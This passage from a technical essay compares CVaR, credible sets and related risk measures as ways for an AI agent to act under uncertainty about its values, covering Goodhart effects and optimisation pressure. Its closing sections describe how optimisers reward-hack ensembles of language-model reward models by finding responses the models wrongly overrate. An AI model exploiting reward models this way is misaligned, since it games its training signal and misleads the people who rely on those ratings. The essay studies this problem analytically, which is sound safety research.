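Only Gupta's sets earned a positive return within the limit. His method could also work with a poor prior. In one simulation with 300 observations, he chose a prior that pushed the portfolio towards buying nothing, and the portfolio broke the risk limit too often only when the prior's weight exceeded 58% of the data's. The experiments support the case against credible regions in high dimensions, but they don't test CVaR over a posterior, because he used CVaR to measure market risk, not to build the sets.

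A similar result holds in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023) adapt Gupta's theorem to show that credible regions can be larger than VaR's implicit sets by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of states. In an inventory task, their VaR method guaranteed a return of 458, compared with 370 for an unweighted credible region and 454 for a weighted one.

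### Protecting one plan or every plan

The case against credible sets is that they protect all policies at once, although an agent carries out only one. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) calls such sets "unnecessarily conservative" because a guarantee for the adopted policy would be enough. In the ten-dimensional example, the adopted plan is worth less than its ellipsoid score with a probability of about one in 100,000, although the engineer's 95% requirement allows 5%. With CVaR the probability is about 2%, which is also below the nominal 5%.

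Someone who wants protection against every plausible hypothesis can use the same geometry to argue against CVaR. In ten dimensions, 93.5% of the posterior lies outside the ellipsoid that reproduces CVaR. If the agent has actions in every direction, then for each weight vector outside the ellipsoid, some action is worth less than its CVaR score. These weight vectors are ordinary hypotheses, and one of them is probably true.

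Both descriptions are correct, but the 2% figure is the relevant one if the agent chooses a single plan using only its posterior, because the choice then adds no information about the truth. Gupta proves that his guarantee holds under this condition and can fail without it. For example, an investor might use a second data set to pick among several equally good portfolios. That data set is also evidence about the true probabilities, so the selected portfolio's probability of failure can differ from the one used in the guarantee. A credible set's guarantee holds regardless of how the plan is selected.

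Experiments by Robey and colleagues show how large the difference can be when something does search for failures. They trained image classifiers to withstand small changes to each picture, so the possible changes correspond to hypotheses. On the CIFAR-10 image collection, the classifier trained with CVaR withstood at least 99% of random changes for 88.6% of pictures, compared with 82.9% for the best competitor, which was trained against worst-case changes. When an attacker searched for a harmful change to each picture, the CVaR classifier classified only 0.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 50.0% for the competitor.

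Repeated decisions raise the same issue without an attacker. Suppose the agent takes ten actions, each of which depends on a different independent weight, and scores them separately by CVaR at α = 0.05. Each has a 2% chance of turning out worse than its score, so the chance that at least one does is 18%. With the 95% ellipsoid, that chance is at most 5% for any number of actions. If only the total matters, the agent can score the ten actions as one plan. If the actions have equal standard deviations, CVaR then subtracts 6.5 times that standard deviation from the expected total, and the ellipsoid subtracts 13.5 times. The total still has only a 2% chance of falling below its CVaR score. But if one action does something irreversible, gains on the other nine don't help, so the 18% chance is the relevant one.

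## How much an improbable hypothesis can matter

H4 has 3% of the posterior in the four-hypothesis example, yet it can determine the choice between Bold and Cautious. Its influence depends on its weight and on how large a loss it assigns to Bold, and each factor affects the two rules differently.

### Changing the weight

Under the coverage test, H4 enters S when the required coverage β reaches 0.97, and Bold's score falls from 5 to −20. The same drop occurs if β stays fixed and H4's weight rises. Suppose β = 0.95 and any weight added to H4 comes from H1. The other three hypotheses then have a total weight of 1 − p_4, so H4 enters S once p_4 reaches 0.05.

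CVaR at α = 0.10 counts all of H4 and fills the rest of the tail with H3. For any p_4 up to 0.10,

CVaR of Bold = [−20 p_4 + 5(0.10 − p_4)] / 0.10 = 5 − 250 p_4.

| Weight of H4 | Bold's minimum over S, β = 0.95 | Action picked | Bold's CVaR, α = 0.10 | Action picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Bold | 5 | Bold |
| 0.010 | 5 | Bold | 2.5 | Bold |
| 0.012 | 5 | Bold | 2 | Tie |
| 0.030 | 5 | Bold | −2.5 | Cautious |
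| 0.049 | 5 | Bold | −7.25 | Cautious |
| 0.050 | −20 | Cautious | −7.5 | Cautious |
| 0.100 | −20 | Cautious | −20 | Cautious |

The choice can still flip under CVaR. The agent picks Bold when H4's weight is 0.0119 and Cautious when it is 0.0121. But the two actions have equal scores at the point where the choice flips, so an agent with slightly wrong weights picks an action that is only slightly worse by its own standard. More generally, if errors in the weights shift every score by at most e, the correct score of the chosen action is within 2e of the best available.

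The hard-set rule lacks this property. When H4 enters S, Bold goes from 3 points above Cautious to 22 points below it. An agent that gives H4 a weight of 0.049 when it should be 0.051 therefore picks Bold, although the correct weight would put Bold 22 points below Cautious.

### Changing the loss

Now let Bold be worth −L under H4. Under the hard-set rule, Bold still scores 5 if H4 is outside S, but −L if H4 is inside (for any L above −5). Under CVaR, for p_4 up to α = 0.10, the score is

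5 − (p_4/α)(5 + L),

which falls in proportion to the loss and has no lower limit. The posterior mean also falls without limit, but more slowly. The table shows how large L must be before Bold does worse than Cautious.

| Weight of H4 | CVaR, α = 0.10 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5 | 220 |
| 0.001 | 295 | 6,890 |
| 0.000001 | About 300,000 | About 6.9 million |

So a one-in-a-million hypothesis can decide the agent's choice if the loss is large enough. This is reasonable if the weight and the loss are both right, but nobody can estimate either well. With L = 20,000, Bold and Cautious tie when H4's weight is about 0.000015. CVaR is still continuous in the weight, but so steep that a change of 0.0001 moves Bold's score by 20 points.

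The result also depends on the units of utility. Multiplying all of H4's utilities by 1,000 gives H4 more influence without making it more probable. Rescaling each hypothesis's utilities to run from 0 to 1 prevents this, because a hypothesis of weight p can then move a CVaR score by at most p/α. But rescaling removes any real difference in how much is at stake under different hypotheses.

With infinitely many hypotheses, CVaR can fail to rank actions. Suppose hypothesis n has weight 1/2^n and gives some action a utility of −2^n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Each hypothesis contributes −1 to the expected utility, which is therefore minus infinity. The worst α of the posterior still contains infinitely many of these contributions, so CVaR is minus infinity at every α. The agent can't distinguish this action from one that is 1,000 points better under every hypothesis, because both score minus infinity.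 The coverage test at β = 0.95 admits only the first five hypotheses and gives the action a score of −32.

### Robustness against extreme observations

Financial researchers have long debated this sensitivity, because banks estimate their risks from data that may contain errors. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, began with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives. At the 1% level, VaR was $8.887 million and expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, was $9.291 million. They then added one more scenario and varied its size. As the added loss grew, the change in VaR soon levelled off, while expected shortfall kept rising. The worst 1% contains only about ten scenarios, so one added loss of $20 million raises expected shortfall by about 12%.

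They measure this with a *sensitivity function*, the rate at which an estimate changes as a new observation gains a little weight. For value hypotheses, suppose a new hypothesis takes a small weight ε, in proportion, from all the others. If it gives the action a utility z below the action's VaR, CVaR changes by approximately

ε × [VaR − CVaR − (VaR − z)/α].

For Bold at α = 0.10, adding a hypothesis with weight 0.001 lowers CVaR by 0.24 if z = −20 and by 10 if z = −1,000. Bold's VaR stays at 5 in both cases.

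Fitting a distribution to the data can make the problem worse. If an analyst fits a normal distribution and uses it to compute risk, the effect of one extreme observation on both VaR and CVaR grows with the square of its size. This is because the estimated standard deviation depends on squared losses, so an outlier affects the whole fitted curve.

Cont and colleagues also prove that robustness conflicts with *subadditivity*, which is superadditivity stated for risks instead of scores. They call an estimate robust if a small change in the distribution behind the data causes only a small change in the distribution of estimates, however large the sample. Moving a tiny probability to an arbitrarily large loss counts as a small change in the distribution behind the data.

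Their argument covers measures that are weighted averages of VaR at different levels. Such a measure is subadditive only if the weight never increases from the worst levels to the better ones. It is robust against every small change only if it puts no weight on levels close to either extreme. The weight in a robust measure therefore starts at zero at the worst levels, and if it never increases from there, it is zero everywhere. So no such measure can be both subadditive and robust.

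Cont and colleagues would give up subadditivity rather than robustness, because they consider a non-robust estimate "of little use in practice", even if the risk measure is coherent. They cite research that found VaR to be subadditive in most practical applications, and other work that found diversification increased tail risk when losses were extremely heavy-tailed.

This objection to CVaR assumes that losses are unbounded. If all utilities lie within a range of width R, moving a probability of ε anywhere in that range changes CVaR by at most εR/α. VaR's robustness is also conditional, because the theorem that establishes it requires a unique quantile at level α, which a finite posterior may not have. For example, Bold's VaR at α = 0.10 stays at 5 until H4's weight exceeds 0.10, then drops to −20. Like the hard-set rule, VaR limits the influence of a distant loss but can jump after a small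 change in weight.

### Why sensitivity to the tail may be desirable

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to the traditional definition of robustness. Two distributions can be close by the usual mathematical standard and still have completely different tails. A measure that gives them similar values must therefore be nearly insensitive to the tail. They consider this dangerous after a financial crisis in which faulty assessments of extreme losses led people to underestimate risk. Even the expected value is not robust by this definition. They propose replacing the division into robust and non-robust measures with an index that runs from zero, for full sensitivity to the tail, to infinity, for robustness in the traditional sense.

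Another reply concerns what happens once people optimise the measure. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, point out that earlier comparisons applied VaR and expected shortfall to the same position, whereas investors would choose different positions under each. Their paper examines whether the measured risk of the position that looks best under an investor's model stays about the same if the true model is slightly different. In several representative problems, it generally stays about the same under expected shortfall but not under VaR.

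This is because optimising VaR tends to produce a position with a large loss whose probability is just small enough not to affect VaR. If that probability has been slightly underestimated, the correct VaR can be much worse than the calculated one. Bold has the same weakness at α = 0.05. Its VaR is 5 if H4's weight is at most 0.05, but −20 if the correct weight is 0.051. An agent that optimises VaR has no reason to avoid actions like this, because a disaster under H4 doesn't affect VaR while H4's weight is at most 0.05.

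Embrechts and colleagues also tried replacing VaR with its worst value over all models close to the investor's own. In the example they could solve, this made the measured risk stable under small errors, but the optimal position still had a small probability of a large loss.

They defend expected shortfall but concede that minimising it may be as problematic as minimising VaR if small errors in the model can produce an infinite expected loss. The abstract of *Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) makes a broader claim against robust risk measures, that they always generate pathological positions known as "Good Deals".

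The two sides differ on whether an extreme observation is more likely to be an error or a warning. Similarly, an extreme hypothesis about values may be an error, a contrived function that happens to fit the evidence, or a warning, if it is the only hypothesis in the posterior that penalises lava.

### Range value-at-risk

Cont and colleagues proposed a compromise that researchers now call *range value-at-risk*. It discards the most extreme part of the tail and averages the rest. If γ is the discarded share of the posterior, the agent ranks the hypotheses from worst to best for the action, skips the first γ of the weight, and averages utility over the weight between γ and α. Fissler and Ziegel (2019), in *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts*, give a formula that needs only two CVaR values:

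range value-at-risk = (α × CVaR at α − γ × CVaR at γ) / (α − γ).

For Bold at α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, this is [0.10 × (−2.5) − 0.01 × (−20)] / 0.09, or about −0.56. The next table varies γ and shows what happens if Bold's utility under H4 is −2,000.

| Share discarded, γ | Bold's score if H4 gives −20 | Bold's score if H4 gives −2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (CVaR) | −2.5 | −596.5 |
| 0.01 | −0.56 | −440.6 |
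| 0.02 | 1.88 | −245.6 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 5 |

In the first case, the agent switches from Cautious to Bold once γ exceeds about 0.0205. In the second case, discarding two-thirds of H4's weight makes little difference because the remaining third still dominates the average. The size of the loss stops mattering only when γ covers all of H4's weight.

Fissler and Ziegel describe this protection by its *breakdown point*, roughly the share of the data that someone must corrupt to move an estimate arbitrarily far. At α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, the breakdown point is 0.10 for VaR, 0.02 for range value-at-risk and 0 for CVaR. *Range Value-at-Risk* (2020) also reports that VaR and range value-at-risk have bounded sensitivity functions.

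Range value-at-risk is also finite for every distribution when γ is above 0 and α is below 1. In the example with weights of 1/2^n, setting γ = 1/32 and α = 1/8 leaves only the hypotheses with utilities of −16 and −32, so the action scores about −21.

As γ approaches α, the measure approaches VaR. *Dynamic portfolio selection under range value-at-risk with logarithmic returns* (2026) treats the width of the averaging window as a way to choose between precise control, similar to VaR, and smoother control, similar to expected shortfall. With N equally weighted samples from a posterior, γ must be at least 1/N to discard the worst one completely.

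A drawback of range value-at-risk is that it can penalise hedging. In the earlier example with hypotheses A, B and C, two actions are each disastrous under a different hypothesis of weight 0.05. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.10, the rule discards the only disaster for each action and scores both at 10. The coin toss between them does badly under both A and B, so the rule discards only half of its bad cases and scores it at −5. The agent therefore prefers either action to the coin toss, even though the coin toss hedges between them.

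Range value-at-risk also discards different hypotheses for different actions, because it ignores whichever are worst for the action under consideration. An engineer who knows which hypothesis is suspect can target it more precisely by lowering its weight directly.

### Errors in the weights

Suppose the agent understates some weights, but no correct weight is more than k times the agent's own. An adversary who works with the correct posterior can then raise the weight of hypothesis i to at most k p_i/α, instead of p_i/α. So the action's CVaR at tail mass α under the correct posterior is at least its CVaR at tail mass α/k under the agent's posterior.

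For example, if H4's correct weight is 0.09 and the extra weight comes from H1, then k = 3. Bold's CVaR at α = 0.10 under the correct weights is −17.5, the same as its CVaR at α = 1/30 under the original posterior. An agent that wants the caution of α = 0.10 despite possible threefold errors can therefore use α = 1/30.

With the same error in the weights, a hard set may contain less of the posterior than the engineer intended. If the agent's weights put at most 5% outside S and the correct weights are at most three times as large, at most 15% of the correct posterior lies outside S. The error may also have no effect. At β = 0.95, the agent excludes H4 whether its weight is 0.03 or 0.045, but a correct weight of 0.06 would bring H4 into S and lower Bold's score by 25 points.

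Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, allow for errors that are not proportional to the weights. They assume that for every level of utility, the true and estimated probabilities of falling at or below that level differ by at most ε. In terms of utilities, if no utility is below m and ε is less than α, then

true CVaR at α ≥ (ε/α) m + (1 − ε/α) × estimated CVaR at α − ε.

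The worst error moves a probability of ε to the lowest possible utility, m. For Bold at α = 0.10, with ε = 0.02 and m = −20, the bound is −7.5. Bold's CVaR equals this bound if H4's weight is 0.05 instead of 0.03. If utilities could be as low as −1,000, the bound would be −203.5. Once ε reaches α, the only lower bound is m, because the error could fill the entire tail.

Their bound in the other direction is a range value-at-risk. The true CVaR is at most the estimated average between ε and α + ε, because the most favourable error removes the worst ε of the posterior and extends the tail upwards to replace it. For Bold, this upper bound is 2.5. With an error of up to 0.02, Bold's true CVaR could therefore be anywhere from −7.5 to 2.5, and the agent can't be sure that Cautious, at 2, is better. An agent that discards the worst ε of the posterior is assuming that the error is as favourable as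 possible.

### Too few samples in the tail

Agents often represent a posterior by N samples, of which only about αN fall in the tail. If an agent draws 100 samples in the four-hypothesis example, its estimate of Bold's CVaR at α = 0.10 depends on about ten of them. Each sample of H4 usually lowers the estimate by 2.5 points. The agent draws three such samples on average, but about 19% of the time it draws none or one and then picks Bold. With 1,000 samples, it picks Bold less than 0.1% of the time.

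Rarer hypotheses need many more samples. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.01, as in Brown and colleagues' machine-replacement experiment, a hypothesis with weight 0.001 supplies on average two of the 20 samples in the tail. There is a 14% chance that it supplies none and a 14% chance that it supplies four or more. If the hypothesis implies a vast loss, the estimated score may therefore omit the loss or give it at least twice its proper weight.

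Pariente and Indelman also apply their bounds to samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error ε is no larger than

√(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

For δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000, the error allowance is 0.027. At α = 0.01, this exceeds the whole tail, so the guaranteed lower bound is just the lowest possible utility. At α = 0.05, the bound is higher, but the lowest possible utility still gets 55% of the weight. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would take about 15,000 samples. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors may be much smaller. Even so, choosing a very small α makes the score depend on the part of the posterior the agent knows least about.

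One response is to take the worst CVaR over all distributions close to the estimated one. Deo (2025) shows in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* that this can greatly overstate the risk at extreme levels. This set of distributions is often a *Wasserstein ball*, which limits how much probability can move and how far. If losses follow a power law, the worst-case CVaR over this ball grows like the ordinary CVaR raised to a power greater than one as the tail fraction shrinks. With lighter tails, it eventually grows faster than any power of the ordinary CVaR.

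Deo instead estimates the shape of the tail at a moderate level, where there are still enough observations, and extrapolates from there with *extreme value theory*, the statistics of rare large values. The set of nearby distributions then excludes those with heavier tails than the estimate. Under standard assumptions about the tail, this preserves the growth rate of the true risk, even at levels too extreme to estimate with sample averages. But the extrapolation requires the tail to be regular, and a separate catastrophic hypothesis like H4 may not follow any pattern in the milder ones.

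### Hypotheses with zero weight

Neither rule can recover a hypothesis whose posterior weight is zero. CVaR's adversary can only multiply weights, so zero stays zero, and the coverage test stops before reaching such a hypothesis. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayes' theorem also multiplies the existing weight by a finite factor. The same is true of a hypothesis that nobody put on the list. Many of the sets of nearby distributions that Deo studies have this limit too, because they are defined by a divergence that is infinite whenever a distribution gives weight to something the estimate rules out.

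An adversary that can add new weight avoids this problem. In the *contamination model* of the statistician Peter Huber, a share ε of the distribution may be replaced by anything at all. Applied to utilities, the worst case is

(1 − ε) × the posterior mean + ε × the lowest possible utility.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) compares Huber's worst case with CVaR, whose adversary can only delete favourable cases and scale up the rest. If utilities have no lower limit, Huber's worst case is minus infinity for any ε above zero.

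Chen and colleagues solve this by handling the bulk of the distribution and its tail separately. They use part of the data to choose a shape, such as an ellipsoid around the mean, and the rest to make it large enough to contain a required share of the distribution with high confidence. The adversary can put its share ε anywhere inside this bulk set, including places with no observations. A separate term bounds the expected loss from outside the set, based on the probability of falling there and an assumed limit on how heavy the losses are.

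If we apply the same idea to value hypotheses, H4 can be inside or outside the bulk. With ε = 0.10, Bold scores about 8.5 if the bulk contains only H1 to H3 and 5.2 if it also contains H4. This jump is 3.3 points, compared with 25 under the hard-set rule. But inside the bulk, H4 receives at least 10% of the adversary's weight however improbable it is, so the jump grows with the size of the loss. Outside the bulk, H4's loss doesn't affect the agent's choice, because Chen and colleagues leave the tail term out of the objective. They also acknowledge that the quantities needed to compute that term generally can't be determined from training data alone.

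Their experiments do show a benefit from letting the adversary add new cases. In one, they trained models to predict house prices in eastern California and tested them in the west. The average error was about $107,000 with their method and $130,000 with CVaR. Over the worst 2% of errors, the averages were $239,000 and $272,000. CVaR could only reweight the eastern houses, whereas the bulk set also allowed combinations of features and prices absent from the training data. An agent could similarly draw its bulk set around a region of possible reward functions and guard against functions it never sampled, but only if those functions use features the agent already represents.

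## What a stronger optimiser can sacrifice under each rule

Optimisation pressure can increase through a wider search or more extreme outcomes. A wider search never lowers the best available score under either rule, but it can lower the utility under a particular hypothesis. More extreme outcomes let large gains under some hypotheses outweigh a disaster under another.

### More actions to choose from

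Suppose the agent discovers new actions and can still take all the old ones. Under the hard-set rule, the highest score cannot fall, because the old best action is still available. Since a score is a minimum over S, the utility of the agent's new choice is at least the old best score under every hypothesis in S. If Cautious was the best action, with a score of 2, the agent's choice will be worth at least 2 under every hypothesis in S, whatever new actions it discovers.

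The agent can still sacrifice anything above this floor. Suppose S contains all four hypotheses, and the best action so far is worth 50 under H1 and 2 under the other three. A new action worth 2.1 under every hypothesis has a higher minimum, so the agent switches to it. The agent loses 47.9 points under H1, which has 60% of the posterior, to gain 0.1 points under each of the others.

There is no limit on how bad a chosen action can be under an excluded hypothesis. If S leaves out H4, an action worth 5.01 under H1, H2 and H3 beats Bold even if it is worth minus a million under H4. Competition for resources can produce such a disaster even though the agent has no reason to seek one. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about an optimiser whose utility function omits some of the features people value. Increasing any feature uses resources, and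 the optimiser's function always increases with the features it includes. At the optimum, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value, because any resources still used for it could have increased an included feature instead.

The minimum or CVaR of several such functions is also a function of this kind, so the theorem applies to a hard set if every member omits the feature, and to CVaR if every hypothesis in the posterior does. The harm depends on how low the feature can go. In one of Neth's examples, people value the sum of happiness x and beauty y, subject to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and x, y ≥ 0. An optimiser that maximises only happiness produces about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. This is worse for people who started with 3 units of each, but slightly better for people who started with 2 of each.

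Under CVaR, the highest score cannot fall either, but the utility under a single hypothesis can. With α = 0.25, an agent that can choose only Cautious has a highest score of 2. When Bold becomes available, the highest score rises to 3.2, but the utility under H4 falls from 2 to −20. If the agent then finds an action worth 20 under H1, H2 and H3 but −100 under H4, the highest score rises again, to 5.6.

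### How far one hypothesis can fall

CVaR does limit this loss if outcomes cannot be arbitrarily good. Suppose some available action, the safe action, has utility at least c under every hypothesis, and no action has utility above M under any hypothesis. The safe action's CVaR is at least c, so the highest CVaR of any available action is too. Let w be the weight of the true hypothesis, and let u be the utility, under that hypothesis, of the action that maximises CVaR.

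If w is at least α, the true hypothesis has a veto, so u is at least c. If w is below α, the adversary can raise the true hypothesis to its cap, w/α, and put the remaining weight on the others, where the utility is at most M. CVaR is the lowest average the adversary can reach, so

c ≤ CVaR of the chosen action ≤ (w/α)u + (1 − w/α)M.

Solving for u and combining the two cases gives

u ≥ M − (M − c) × max(1, α/w).

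The next table applies this bound to H4, with w = 0.03 and c = 2 from Cautious.

| | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.03 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | −17 | −227 | −2,327 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | −57 | −717 | −7,317 |
| Posterior mean (α = 1) | −257 | −3,167 | −32,267 |
| Hard set with H4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard set without H4 | No floor | No floor | No floor |

No better bound is possible from these assumptions. At α = 0.25 and M = 10, an action worth 10 under H1, H2 and H3 but −56 under H4 has a CVaR of 2.08, so the agent prefers it to Cautious.

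The floor falls as M rises, even though M describes only how good outcomes can be. At α = 0.25, H4 gets at most 12% of the weight in an action's score, and the other hypotheses in the tail get at least 88%. One point of gain under those hypotheses can therefore offset 7.3 points of loss under H4. It can offset 2.3 points at α = 0.10 and 32.3 points under the posterior mean. A smaller α slows the fall, but the floor still depends on M unless α ≤ w.

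### Demski's threshold of one half

The bound also explains the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a hypothesis is guaranteed consideration only if its weight is above one half. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the true hypothesis conflicts completely with the rest, so that one action is worth 1 under the true hypothesis and 0 under every other, while a second action is worth 0 under the true hypothesis and 1 under every other. A coin toss between the two actions is worth 1/2 under every hypothesis, so c = 1/2.

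With α = 1, CVaR is the posterior mean, and the bound becomes u ≥ 1 − 1/(2w). This is above zero only if w is above one half, which is Demski's threshold. For a smaller α, the bound is u ≥ 1 − α/(2w) whenever w is below α, so the threshold falls to α/2. At α = 0.10, a hypothesis needs more than 5% of the posterior for its bound to be above zero, and H4 has only 3%.

In this conflict the outcome changes abruptly at the threshold. With α = 0.10, the agent takes the action that is worthless under the truth when w = 0.04, but tosses the coin when w = 0.06. The protection depends on the coin toss being available. Without it, the agent would take the same worthless action at w = 0.06 too, because that action scores 0.4 and the alternative scores 0.

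Demski expects real cases to be better than this worst case, because the plausible hypotheses all gained their weight by fitting the same human judgements and so should agree about a good deal. This agreement raises c, the value that some action reaches under every hypothesis. For utilities between 0 and 1, the general threshold is α(1 − c), so if c is 0.9, CVaR at α = 0.25 guarantees a value above 0 under any hypothesis with more than 2.5% of the posterior. The value under H4 would then be at least 0.17. Demski doubts that overlap alone is enough. A wider search gives some reason for this doubt, because although the compromise always remains available, the search can find actions that exploit the remaining disagreements.

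### Higher stakes

Suppose we make Bold more extreme by multiplying all its utilities by t, so that it is worth 10t, 8t, 5t and −20t under the four hypotheses, and leave Cautious at 2 and Mixed unchanged.

| Rule | The agent picks Bold when | Utility under H4 at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | t is above 0.56 | −2,000 |
| Hard set without H4 | t is above 0.4 | −2,000 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | t is above 0.625 | −2,000 |
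| CVaR, α = 0.16 | t is above 4 | −2,000 |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | Never | 2 |
| Hard set with H4 | Never | 2 |

This happens because both rules are positively homogeneous, or *scale invariant*, so Bold's score is proportional to t. If the score is positive at one scale, it is positive at every scale and eventually exceeds the score of any fixed alternative as t grows. Raising the stakes never makes Bold attractive if its score is negative. Under CVaR, the two cases are separated by α = 0.15, where Bold scores exactly zero.

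Neither rule makes the agent more careful as the stakes rise. For α between 0.15 and 0.20, the agent becomes bolder. At α = 0.16, it picks Cautious when Bold could lose 20 points under H4, but picks Bold once the possible loss exceeds 80. It switches because Bold's gains grow with the stakes while Cautious still offers 2 points.

One can defend scale invariance by arguing that utilities already measure how bad an outcome is, so a loss of 2,000 should count exactly 100 times as much as a loss of 20. This defence assumes that the weights are equally trustworthy at every scale. Suppose H4's correct weight is 0.07, and the agent has wrongly given 0.04 of that to H1. With the correct weights, Bold's CVaR at α = 0.25 is −1.28t, so picking Bold over Cautious is a mistake of 3.3 points at t = 1 and 130 points at t = 100. The same error in the weights leads to a larger loss as the stakes grow, and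 the rule does not adjust for this.

### Armstrong's reply

In the discussion under Demski's essay, Stuart Armstrong replies that the threshold of one half holds only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If it instead falls steeply when some key variable runs out, the agent's sacrifice is likely to be limited. He describes the best utility function as something like a smoothed minimum of several features, so that plenty of one cannot make up for the absence of another.

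Suppose, for example, that an agent gives a share x of its resources to what is valuable under H4 and 1 − x to what is valuable under H1, H2 and H3. In one version, utility under each hypothesis equals the corresponding share. In the other, it equals the logarithm of that share, which falls without limit as the share approaches zero.

| Rule | H4's share, linear utility | H4's share, logarithmic utility |
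|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0 | 3% |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0 | 12% |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 0 | 30% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| Hard set with H4 | 50% | 50% |
| Hard set without H4 | 0 | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, even the posterior mean gives H4 a share equal to its weight, and CVaR gives it a share equal to the weight the adversary assigns it. Armstrong's point therefore holds for both rules, but not for a hypothesis that a hard set has excluded.

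The size of the protected share also depends on the other hypotheses. Suppose utility is logarithmic under H4 but linear under the rest, and the agent has R units of resources. At α = 0.25, it allocates about 0.14 units to H4 whether R is 100 or a million. That is enough to prevent a catastrophic loss under H4, but it is a shrinking fraction of the total as R grows. Keeping the share constant requires diminishing returns under the other hypotheses too.

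Demski agrees that further assumptions are necessary but is reluctant to make them about resources. The assumptions might also fail for H4. An agent that has never seen lava has little evidence about whether its harm is steep, gradual or nil.

Armstrong extends the argument in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* by comparing a weighted sum of utility functions with their minimum. His agent knows all the relevant variables but doesn't know which ones matter or how. Some may be valuable in proportion to their amount. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary for anything to have value, and others, such as the balance of happiness over suffering, may be disastrous below zero. Each hypothesis about which variables matter and how gives one utility function.

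Suppose exactly one of a trillion trillion candidate variables is truly necessary, and the agent can't tell which. Under the weighted sum, letting one of them go negative reduces utility by a trillion-trillionth, so the agent will take that risk for a modest gain. An agent that maximises the minimum treats every variable as necessary and refuses. Armstrong considers this a serious error, and he shows that it gets worse if one candidate is already negative. Ordinary value then no longer affects the minimum, so the agent would reduce that value almost to zero for a tiny chance of restoring the one variable.

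He concludes that any good reason for using a minimum can be turned into a better weighted sum, though he says he has not fully proved this. If the sum has a known problem, the engineer can estimate how bad it is and change the weights or the functions accordingly. He admits that a crude minimum could be safer in practice than an elaborate sum, because people may be poor at accounting for their own biases. A commenter adds the case of an opponent who lays landmines where they will do the most damage, so a driver who can't predict the opponent has to plan for the worst placement.

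The minimax theorem supplies a weighted sum that matches CVaR's choice, but the weights depend on which plans are available. An engineer who fixed the weights in advance would therefore have to anticipate the plans a stronger optimiser will discover.

### Searching for the posterior's errors

A stronger optimiser also finds more actions on which the posterior is wrong, and picking the highest score favours the ones it overrates.

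Rare large errors make this much worse, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows for proxies whose errors follow a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest that keeping less than a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the top-scoring options can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all options. By this estimate, an agent should keep at least nearly half the options when the correlation is 0.9, and at least 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the true utility of the selected options falls without limit as the agent selects harder. The errors in this case average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tail is thickest where the goal is lowest.

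These results concern a single proxy, and a pessimistic score is harder to inflate than a mean. Under the posterior mean, one hypothesis that overrates an action can raise the score without limit. Under CVaR, an overrating hypothesis moves to the top of the ranking and normally out of the tail, so the score can rise without limit only if hypotheses with more than 1 − α of the weight all overrate the action. Under the hard-set rule, it can do so only if every member of S overrates the action. If the true hypothesis is in S, the score cannot exceed the true utility.

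This problem arises in practice when training language models. Developers often train them against a *reward model*, a network that learns from comparisons between responses to predict how people would rate a new one. To allow for errors, they can train several reward models and combine their ratings. This *ensemble* is a rough stand-in for a posterior. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how an optimiser that maximises the ensemble's average quickly finds responses that some members, but not all, rate too highly.

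Suppose each of five equally weighted models badly overrates one response in ten, independently of the others. About 41% of responses are badly overrated by at least one model, which is enough to inflate the mean. CVaR at α = 0.4 averages the two lowest ratings, so it is inflated only when at least four models overrate the same response, which happens for about one response in 2,200. The minimum is inflated only when all five do, which happens for one in 100,000. An optimiser that tries 12,500 responses will almost certainly find one that inflates CVaR, and has a 12% chance of finding one that inflates the minimum.

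This advantage disappears if the models make the same mistakes. If 1% of responses exploit a weakness that all five share, a search of 100 responses has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and no rule based only on the ratings will reject it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several such weaknesses in ensembles. Summarisation models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those tuned for quality wrote too much, and assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

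*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an ensemble's ratings cannot reveal an error that all its models share. If a response's true quality were one point lower and every model's error one point higher, the ratings would not change. Agreement among the models is therefore no evidence that they are right. Likewise, taking the minimum or CVaR over value hypotheses cannot reveal that they all overrate the same action.

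They also calculate how search amplifies the error in an average. If J models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the average of their ratings has error variance

v = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

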